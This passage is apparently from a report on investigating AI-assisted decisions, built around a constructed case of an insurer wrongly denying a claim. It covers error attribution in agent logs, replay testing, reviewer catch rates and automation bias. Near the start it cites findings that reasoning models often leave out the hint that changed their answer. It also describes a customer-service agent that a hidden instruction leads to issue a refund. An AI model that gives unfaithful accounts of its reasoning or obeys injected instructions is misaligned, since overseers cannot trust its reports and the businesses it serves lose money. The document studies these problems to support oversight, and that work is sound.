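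Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached a decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether that record is accurate in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The results show that fluent, detailed reasoning can omit what changed the answer, though both models are now several generations old and newer ones may do better or worse.

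Asking the model to check its own reasoning afterwards is not much better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers showed models an identically worded wrong claim, either as the model's own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models explicitly corrected the claim more often when it was presented as coming from elsewhere, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

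The model's stated reasoning can still suggest what to test. In the constructed case, it led investigators to the evidence of necessity, and so to the documents. They can also read the reasons the model gave in the 4 runs that ended in denial despite the letter. If the model also stated in those runs that there was no evidence, that reason is false, and the model sometimes overlooks a letter it has received. That would be a small, separate fault in the weights or the instructions.

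### Finding the faulty step among several agents

An insurer might use one AI agent to find documents, another to summarise them and a third to recommend payment or denial. If the first agent misses the letter, the summary and the recommendation will also be wrong, and the log will contain three faulty steps that result from a single mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can find the origin of a failure by reading the log. The researchers called a mistake a "decisive error" if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned failure into success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers.

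The model named the right agent most often when it was given the whole log at once, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time on the shorter logs and 12% on the longer ones. The model found the exact step most often when it was shown the log one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 19% of the time on the shorter logs and 4% on the longer ones. On the longest logs, accuracy fell almost to zero.

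Accuracy has since improved, but not enough to base a finding on. In *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model traces how an error spread through the log, proposes repairs and judges whether each would have worked, without running any of them. The method finds the exact step in 44.4% of the shorter Who&When logs and in 22% to 31% of the longer ones, depending on the language model. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

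Tests on artificial errors give much higher figures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a log by their wording. It found 90.9% of the errors that researchers had planted in otherwise successful runs, but only 27.1% and 37.5% of those in two collections of natural failures. Planted errors may stand out by their style, since the program still found 86.8% of them when their content words were masked. On agent systems that were not in its training data, the program was right 49.0% of the time overall, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the last step.

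These tools are better at drawing up a shortlist. In the collection where RecordRoute's first choice was right 37.5% of the time, its top three choices included the annotated error in 78% of cases. Investigators could then test three steps by replay instead of thirty.

### Editing one step and rerunning the rest

Several methods from 2026 do test the steps by restoring the agents' work at a chosen point, changing one step and rerunning everything after it. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, chooses to pay, makes the payment and then confirms it to the customer. In the log, the harm appears at the step that issued the refund, but the agent had committed to it one step earlier, when it chose to pay.

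Shah's software finds such points by rerunning a step many times with the same model and measuring how often the result changes. Rerunning an early step also reruns every later one, so a harmless early step can appear influential. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which rerunning still makes a clear difference. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers so far. The method would also miss the fault in the denied claim if the retrieval software drops the letter every time, because rerunning that step would return the same five documents. Investigators have to find such a fault by replacing the step's output with a correct one, as they did when they added the letter.

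*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does replace steps. It counted 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) as repaired after correcting a step, but it could rerun the remaining steps only for the coding tasks. For the other 354 repairs, it predicted that the change would have worked. Its repair rate was lowest, at 21.9%, on a set of hard web questions where many failures came from information the agent had never retrieved. The denied claim is a failure of that kind, because the model lacked a letter that no edit to its reasoning could supply.

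Many failed runs succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed, so a successful rerun does not prove that a repair worked. *MASIF* (2026) compared corrected replays with unchanged ones in seven set-ups. In one, which used mathematics problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and correcting the faulty step brought no clear additional benefit. In four others, the correction helped substantially. Unaided successes are a problem for methods with a lenient test, such as the earlier DoVer, which accepts a repair that works in two of three replays (*Repairs for Whom?*, 2026). If every failed run had a 42.1% chance of succeeding unaided, 38% of useless repairs would pass that test.

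Luan and colleagues found a case where a correct answer did not show that the fault had been repaired. Their agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages they retrieved lacked the data. In one rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general weather patterns. Across all 536 failures, rerunning the whole task up to three times produced an accepted answer in 6.9% of cases. Correcting a single step produced one in 20.2% of cases when their software had flagged the step as suspicious, and in 3.7% when the step was chosen at random. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing a better step from the benefit of the advice that came with the correction.

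*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark that includes the comparison with unchanged replays. It uses 62 failures by AI agents that handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Another model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its earlier state, checks that every earlier observation matches the record exactly, and lets the original agent continue five times from the replacement. It also lets the agent continue five times from its own original action, and subtracts the second success rate from the first. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, and without the subtraction any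 diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

In one of these failures, the agent had not properly told a customer about compensation for late deliveries. Seven models rewrote its email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five when nothing was changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five replays from that point with nothing changed. A person reading the log might have found either diagnosis convincing.

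Canale and Soulis left out failures that often disappeared on a restart, so their figures apply to stable errors. The denied claim is a stable error, since it came out right in only 3 of 100 unchanged runs. They also caution that a repair can work at a step other than the one where the error began. Changing the last agent's output from "deny" to "pay" would correct this claim every time, but the retrieval software would still leave letters out of other patients' files.

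## Testing the reviewer's part

The replays explain why the model recommended denying the claim, but not why the nurse approved the denial after 9 seconds without opening a document. Investigators first have to find out whether the nurse could have reviewed the claim properly. The 9 seconds are evidence about the nurse's conduct if there was plenty of time for a review, but mainly about the insurer's quota if it left no time for one.

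### Whether a real review was possible

A reviewer needs time, information, training, and the authority to override a recommendation without penalty. Time is the easiest to check. The quota of 400 claims in eight hours leaves 72 seconds for each. To learn how long a proper review takes, investigators can time several nurses as they read a sample of ordinary files with no quota. In the constructed case, it takes four minutes. At that pace, a nurse could review 120 files in a shift, or 30% of the quota, so a nurse who has to decide all 400 must rush most of them. If each unread claim takes 9 seconds to approve, the nurse has time to read 109 files in full and must quickly approve the other 291.

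The quota left too little time to read every file, but the nurse could still have read this one. Investigators can check the log of the nurse's day to see whether time was the obstacle. If it contains about 109 viewings of four minutes and 291 of 9 seconds, the nurse used the whole shift and had to leave most files unread. If all 400 viewings lasted 9 seconds, lack of time does not explain why this file went unread. Investigators should also ask how the nurse chose which files to read. The screen described the model's confidence in this denial as "high", so if managers had told nurses to concentrate on low-confidence claims, the nurse was following instructions by skipping this file.

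A much shorter check might have been enough. A nurse could have opened the documents tab and read six titles in perhaps 15 seconds, and one of those titles would have been that of a hospital letter. The quota allowed time for this on every claim, but a nurse had little reason to do it without knowing that the model might not have seen the whole file.

Investigators therefore also have to look at what information and training the nurses had. The screen showed no warning about the missing letter, but the training materials would show whether the insurer had told nurses that the retrieval software can miss documents. Attendance records would not show this, because a course can teach staff to operate the software without covering how it fails.

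The nurse had formal authority to override the model. Investigators can check whether nurses could use that authority without penalty by comparing the pay, appraisals and disciplinary records of nurses who often overrode the model with those of nurses who rarely did. They can also count how often supervisors reversed an override, and find out what happened to nurses who missed the quota. If nurses who read files thoroughly lost their bonuses for being slow, they had little practical freedom to override the model.

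### What the reviewer did

Time on screen and the list of opened documents can rule out a review more reliably than they can prove one. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person reads about 36 words in 9 seconds, so the nurse cannot have read the patient's file.

Both measures need to be compared with those of the nurse's colleagues. If most of the department's nurses approve high-confidence denials in about 9 seconds, this nurse's conduct was normal there, and investigators should ask how it became so. If colleagues with the same quota usually open the documents tab, the nurse's own habits need more explanation.

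The override rate is the figure managers are most likely to have, and it is easy to misread. Suppose three departments each handle 400 claims a day and override 8 recommendations, or 2%.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong decisions that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Department B | 40 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Department C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

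Department A has a good model and excellent reviewers. Department B has a much worse model, and its reviewers miss four errors in five. The reviewers in department C replace right answers with wrong ones. In general, the override rate is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers override, and *f* is the share of right ones that they override. A single observed rate cannot determine three unknowns. Raising the rate is no remedy either, because a manager who demanded more overrides might get more of the kind in department C.

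### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An insurer can measure *c* directly with seeded errors, which are known wrong recommendations that it puts into reviewers' queues. In the constructed case, the insurer seeds 200 wrong denials, and the nurses catch 62 of them, or 31%. The 95% interval is

0.31 ± 1.96√(0.31 × 0.69/200) = 0.31 ± 0.064

or about 25% to 37%. The Wilson formula used for the replays gives almost the same range. Wrong denials of this kind are therefore much more likely to pass the nurses than to be stopped, and the insurer can no longer cite a low override rate as evidence that the model is nearly always right. If a department with this catch rate overrode 2% of recommendations, all of them wrong ones, about 6.5% of its recommendations would be wrong. Some 18 errors would get through in every 400 claims.

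The 31% catch rate is close to the 30% of files that nurses have time to read. Nurses would get about this score if they read as many files as they could, chosen more or less at random, and caught every error in those. But they would also get about the same score if they skimmed every file and noticed a third of the errors. The logs of the seeded claims can help distinguish these cases. If the nurses opened the documents in nearly all of the 62 claims they caught and in few of the 138 they missed, they are good at spotting errors when they read. The insurer can also repeat the test with a quota of 120. If the catch rate then rises to 90%, the quota was the main obstacle, but if it stays near 31%, more time alone will not help.

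Seeds have to resemble the errors that matter. A denial addressed to the wrong patient would test whether nurses read the name at the top of the page, and a high score would be little evidence about missing letters. For this inquiry, the seeds should be denials that look reasonable on the summary screen but conflict with a document in the file. The test also needs recommendations that the insurer knows to be right, since a nurse who rejected everything would catch all 200 seeds.

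The department's score is a weak guide to any one nurse's performance. If the nurse who approved the denied claim received 20 of the seeds and caught 6, the interval for that nurse would run from about 15% to 52%. The department's interval is also somewhat too narrow if some nurses are consistently better than others, because the formula treats the 200 results as independent.

### The risks of seeding a live queue

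The most serious risk is that a seeded denial reaches a patient. The nurses missed 138 seeds, and if the insurer had made them by altering real recommendations on open claims, the test could have denied treatment to 138 people. The insurer should use copies of closed claims, with the identifying details changed, and the software should block any decision on them from taking effect. Two people should check that this block works before the test begins.

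Seeds also take up working time. At four minutes each, 200 files take more than 13 hours to read. If the quota stays the same, nurses have to take that time from real patients. The insurer can avoid this by counting seeded claims towards the quota and assigning fewer real ones.

Nurses who discover a seeded claim may warn their colleagues, and all of them may read more carefully for a week, which would raise the measured catch rate above the usual one. Seeding a few claims continuously disturbs the work less than a short campaign, and it gives the insurer a catch rate from before any harm. A test that starts after the denied claim becomes known will measure nurses who are already looking for missing letters.

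Nurses may reasonably see secret tests as a trap. The insurer can tell them in advance that it seeds errors, but not which claims contain them, report results only for the department as a whole, and promise not to discipline anyone for a few misses. It should keep a list of the seeded claims outside the claims department so that nobody later mistakes a seeded denial for a real one.

### Experiments with wrong recommendations

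Researchers did much the same in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free recommendations, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7.

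These doctors had most of what the nurse lacked. They had more than 12 minutes for each case, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and were free to ignore the recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% chose to consult them. Good working conditions therefore don't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, and an investigator should not assume that a nurse with four minutes per file would have caught them.

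The trial does not show how many of the mistakes were interaction errors. Every doctor was offered some AI recommendations, and the correct ones may have raised the comparison group's scores. Part of the gap could therefore come from help the other doctors did not get, rather than harm from bad advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to measuring interaction errors, because they recorded each doctor's answer before and after the doctor saw the AI system's. They gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the doctors saw the system's answer and its sources. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

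The doctors' response to wrong advice depended heavily on the citations. In 48 decisions, a doctor started with the right answer and the system then offered a wrong one. When the doctor judged that none of the cited sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the misleading citations at random, so those questions may have been harder. But the result matters for the denied claim because, if the nurse had opened the five documents behind the recommendation, they would have appeared to support "no evidence of medical necessity". The letter that contradicted it was the sixth document, which the model never received. Checking a model's sources can increase a reviewer's confidence in an error when the error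 comes from missing information.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Reviewers did much better in a randomised trial in lung pathology, where specialists interpreted tissue samples with and without AI assistance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist adopted the model's error and became less accurate as a result. The total is low partly because the model made few errors.

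Experiments on hiring have instead measured whether reviewers remove a bias from the recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Four of the five were qualified and had CVs of similar quality. Two of these four were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose the two groups at about equal rates. When the simulated AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was.

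The similar CVs help to explain such a high figure. Participants had no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so the recommendation could act as a tie-breaker. The experiment does not show that they would have followed the AI in choosing a clearly worse candidate, because the AI never recommended one. The fifth candidate was unqualified, with a CV describing experience in a different occupation, and served to check whether participants were paying attention. Participants chose this candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), and Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials. The 90% therefore describes people who had at least noticed which candidate was unqualified.

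Professionals in a larger experiment followed the AI far less. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, European Commission Joint Research Centre) reports an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

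The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the frequent overrides were not a sign of effective review, because the discriminatory model still shifted choices against women and Italians, and the professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

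Catch rates vary too much between these experiments for an investigator to apply one of them to a claims department. They depend on the task, the incentives and the kind of error, so a department's own seeded errors are better evidence. The experiments still undermine the assumption that any competent reviewer would have noticed a wrong recommendation, because in most of them many competent people did not.

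### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the protection the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because officials and the public feel safer when a person makes the final decision. If the system then causes harm, the vendor and the policymakers who chose it face less pressure to answer for the harm.

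Green's argument is about governments, but it also applies to the constructed insurer. Telling patients or a regulator that "a licensed nurse reviews every denial" could reassure them, but it would be less reassuring if the letter added that the nurses had caught 31% of seeded errors. The same criticism applies to the requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, because awareness doesn't guarantee that they will catch more errors.

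The newer evidence weakens Green's first claim somewhat. The pathologists avoided most of their model's errors, and the dermatology doctors corrected nearly five times as many of their own mistakes as the system introduced. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But Green's second claim still holds, because evidence that people can catch errors in some settings does not justify a policy that assumes they will in all of them. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposes that organisations should measure whether human oversight prevents harm, and should not rely on it where the measurements show that it fails.

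There is less evidence on how to improve reviews than there is that reviews fail. Asking reviewers for their own view first looks promising. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. An organisation can therefore record a doctor's independent view and still benefit from the AI. Chanda and colleagues also had doctors answer first, then rate every source before deciding. Their accuracy rose by nearly 12 points, but no group skipped these steps, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

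Other measures have weaker support. In the hiring experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

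The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right. The nurse in the denied claim also lacked both. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends providing them, along with monitoring the results of joint decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance. The experiment did not test these remedies, but an insurer could check whether they work by seeding errors before and after adopting them.

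### Review time as evidence in court

Lawsuits against two American health insurers depend on whether doctors really reviewed denials. In both cases, the distinction between the plaintiffs' allegations and any court findings matters.

The figures for Cigna's rapid denials come from journalists' reporting and the plaintiffs' complaints. If they are right, a simple capacity check counts strongly against Cigna. One doctor's 60,000 denials in a month of 160 working hours would leave less than 10 seconds for each, even if that doctor had no other duties. Cigna denies that the process, called PxDx, is "powered by AI or an algorithm". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes it as a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. This description of the software may be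 accurate, but it does not answer the complaint that doctors never looked at the patients' files.

In spring 2025, a federal judge in California let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The ruling addressed whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, and did not find that any doctor had failed to review a file. The case was still pending in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

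The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool whose estimates include how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that the company used it in place of doctors to deny coverage, although it had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians deny coverage, after an individual review and without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but must refer possible denials to about 122 medical directors. New medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

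These are the company's assertions, but they suggest how to test them. Anyone who knows how many cases the coordinators refer each day can divide the doctors' daily working hours by that number and compare the result with the time a proper review takes. How the cases reach the doctors is also worth checking. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though it says they ultimately rely on their own judgement. If the tool prompts earlier reviews, it could lead to more referrals, and perhaps more denials, even if no doctor saw its estimate.

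In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over much of the evidence such an inquiry needs. The order covers training materials, documents on whether the designers meant nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, projected savings on this kind of care, and the work of the company's internal AI review board. It also covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether staff were free to disagree with the tool. The plaintiffs will learn less about the model than about the staff, because the company does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

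The order leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. It cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019, when the company began using naviHealth, the contractor that runs the tool. The timing gives the plaintiffs a reason to look further, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the increase alone cannot show which of them was responsible. In May 2026, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

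### Why reviewers' own accounts are weak evidence

When investigators ask the nurse what happened, the answer may be unreliable. Memory and hindsight can distort it, and the nurse may describe what they usually do instead of what they did in this case. Fear for their job may also influence what they say.

Even an honest reviewer with a good memory may not know how much a recommendation affected them. After the hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked participants to rate the quality and importance of the AI's recommendations. When the AI had favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates than they were without recommendations. Participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them shifted by 49.3% on average when the AI's bias ran against common stereotypes,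 but by only 4% when it matched them. These analyses were exploratory, so the exact figures may not hold up. Still, a nurse who says "I made up my own mind" may have been strongly influenced by a recommendation.

People can be wrong about their strengths too. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases, though in the experiment most would have earned more by following it. A reviewer who admits to trusting the AI may instead underestimate their own part in the decision, since they might have denied the claim without it.

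Reviewers are much better witnesses to their working conditions. A nurse can tell investigators that a supervisor discouraged overrides, that the documents tab often took a minute to load, or that everyone approved high-confidence denials near the end of a shift. The claims software may not have recorded any of this. Investigators should interview nurses separately and early, before showing them the logs, and ask about their habits as well as the particular claim. If a nurse says they always open the documents for expensive treatments, investigators can check this against every expensive claim the nurse handled that year.

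## Separating the model, the reviewer and their interaction

The replays show that the missing letter produced the recommendation to deny, and the seeded errors show that nurses miss most wrong denials. Neither test shows whether this nurse would have paid the claim without that recommendation. Investigators cannot repeat the nurse's review, because the nurse now knows how the claim turned out. But they can measure how often the department's nurses make errors with and without a recommendation, and use those rates to estimate how likely an interaction error is.

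### Sorting the errors on 1,000 claims

Suppose the insurer takes 1,000 closed claims and has a panel of clinicians read every file in full to determine the right decision. It reruns the model on each claim. One group of nurses then decides all the claims without the model's recommendation, and a second, comparable group decides them with the recommendation on the screen. Both groups work to the usual quota. The results below are invented, like the denied claim.

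The model is wrong on 80 claims. The nurses working without it are wrong on 100, including 20 of those 80.

| | Nurses alone right | Nurses alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 840 | 80 | 920 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The nurses who see the recommendations correct 25 of the model's 80 errors, or 31%, which matches their catch rate on seeded errors. They approve the other 55 and override 15 correct recommendations, so 70 decisions end up wrong.

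To divide up those 70, investigators have to work out what the same nurses would have decided unaided. If wrong advice never corrects a wrong answer, a nurse who would have denied a valid claim unaided still denies it when the model recommends denial. On that assumption, the 20 claims that the model and the nurses each get wrong alone stay wrong and are among the 55 approved errors. The nurses would have decided the other 35 correctly without the recommendation, so those are interaction errors.

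The 15 wrong overrides are the reviewers' errors, because the model had given them the right answer. This attribution needs a matching assumption, that right advice never leads a reviewer to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. A nurse who distrusts the model might reject a sound recommendation because the model made it, and that would also be an interaction error.

Half of the 70 errors come from the interaction, but the recommendations still reduce errors overall. Nurses working alone would make 100 errors. The recommendations prevent 65 of those and cause 35 new ones. The nurses also improve on the model, since they correct 25 of its errors and add 15 of their own. If the insurer responded to the denied claim by hiding all recommendations, it would prevent the 35 errors but bring back the 65. It would do better to try to prevent the 35 directly, for instance with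 an on-screen notice when the model has not received the whole file.

### From the department to one nurse

In the denied claim, a nurse approved a wrong recommendation, as nurses did 55 times in the test. If the claim is otherwise typical of those 55 cases, there is a 64% chance (35/55) that the nurse would have decided it correctly alone.

That figure depends on the assumption about wrong advice. To see what happens without it, let *k* be the number of the 55 approved errors that the nurses would also have made alone. They would have been wrong alone on only 20 of the model's 80 errors, so *k* lies between 0 and 20. The share they would have got right alone is

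(55 − *k*)/55

which is 64% if *k* is 20 and 100% if *k* is 0. For *k* to be 0, the 25 corrections would have to include all 20 claims that the nurses would have got wrong unaided. That would be an odd pattern, but a milder version is plausible. A nurse who reads "no evidence of medical necessity" might go looking for the evidence and find a letter that they would otherwise have missed.

More generally, suppose the model makes *n* wrong recommendations, and nurses would decide *r* of those claims correctly alone but approve *m* of the recommendations. The number of interaction errors among the approvals is then at least *r* + *m* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *r* and *m*. Here the minimum is 60 + 55 − 80 = 35 and the maximum is 55. The assumption therefore gives the lowest possible figure, so an investigator who doubts it can still report that at least 64%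 of the approvals were interaction errors.

Even "at least 64%" is too firm, because the 60 correct decisions out of 80 are a sample, with a 95% Wilson interval of 65% to 83%. Applying the formula to that range puts the minimum between 48% and 76%, without accounting for any uncertainty in the 55. Because that range extends below 50%, an investigator who needed to show that the recommendation more likely than not made the difference would want a larger test.

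The denied claim may also differ from the average wrong recommendation, because its decisive document was in a tab that the nurse had to open. If nurses working alone under the quota rarely open that tab, they would have missed the letter too, and the chance of an interaction error on such claims would be well below 64%. The insurer could repeat the calculation using only claims with a missing document, though a set of 1,000 might contain only a dozen.

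### The data behind each figure

| Figure | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|
| 80 model errors | The right answer to every claim, and the model's recommendation |
| 100 errors by nurses alone | Decisions that nurses made with the recommendation hidden |
| 20 errors in common | The hidden recommendation, stored beside each unaided decision |
| 25 corrections and 15 wrong overrides | Decisions made with the recommendation showing, and the right answers |
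| The split of 55 into 35 and 20 | Each nurse's view before and after seeing the recommendation, or the assumption |

The third row is easy to overlook. If the insurer knew only that the model made 80 errors and the nurses 100, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 80 errors, and the share of interaction errors among the approvals could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Establishing the right answer for each file takes the most work. At four minutes a file, one clinician needs 67 hours to read 1,000 files, and the panel needs more than one clinician for the doubtful ones. Successful appeals take less work to collect, but they are a biased source because many patients with valid claims never appeal.

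The provisional decisions suggested earlier would supply the data for the last row. If each nurse in a department of 25 recorded eight a day, the department would have 1,000 after five working days, and about 80 of them would involve a wrong recommendation. Investigators could then count directly how often nurses changed a right answer to a wrong one. The count would be somewhat artificial, because people may defend an answer more stubbornly when they have just committed to it.

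### Experiments that compare people, AI systems and both together

In live work, the right answer to some cases is never known. A judge who demands bail from an arrested person cannot learn whether that person would have behaved well if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem using an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The experiment used the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that estimates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In a random half of cases, a judge received the algorithm's scores and a recommendation on bail. In the other half, the judge decided without them.

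Random assignment means that both halves contain, on average, the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. That share is unknown, but suppose it is 70%. If 55% of the people in the half with scores go free and behave well, the judge has imposed unnecessary bail on 15% of that half. If the figure in the half without scores is 58%, unnecessary bail there is 12%. The scores have therefore increased unnecessary bail by 3 percentage points, and the increase would still be 3 points if the unknown share were 75%. Researchers can thus measure the difference in errors without knowing either error rate. The method requires that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so arrested people must not learn whether the judge saw their scores.

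The algorithm's performance is harder to measure because it never decided a case alone. Where it recommended release and the judge imposed bail, the outcome under release is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds using the best and worst possible outcomes for such cases, similar to the bounds of 64% and 100% above. These bounds are narrower when the judge and algorithm agree more often.

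Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases. Seeing the scores raised the judge's agreement with the recommendations from about 70% to 75% but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a language model given the same information. The data were interim and covered around 40% of the cases enrolled, so they offer the results as an illustration of the method.

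An insurer could copy the design by hiding the recommendation on a random share of live claims. A result near zero would not prove that the recommendations are harmless. If they prevented 35 errors in a department and caused 35 others, the average effect would be zero, but 35 patients would still have grounds for complaint.

Other experiments compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 of these experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall appeared only in tasks where people choose between set options, as claims reviewers do. The combination beat both people alone and AI alone when people were the better of the two, but did worse than AI alone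 when the AI was better.

One of the pooled experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. So for every 100 reviews, participants wrongly overrode the AI four more times than they corrected it. In the constructed department, nurses' corrections outnumber their wrong overrides 25 to 15, so the nurses do better than the average result of these experiments would suggest.

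Newer evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the shortfall might be fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in a largely new set of studies that used generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination trailed the better party by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in too many ways to show that dividing the work was the reason. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

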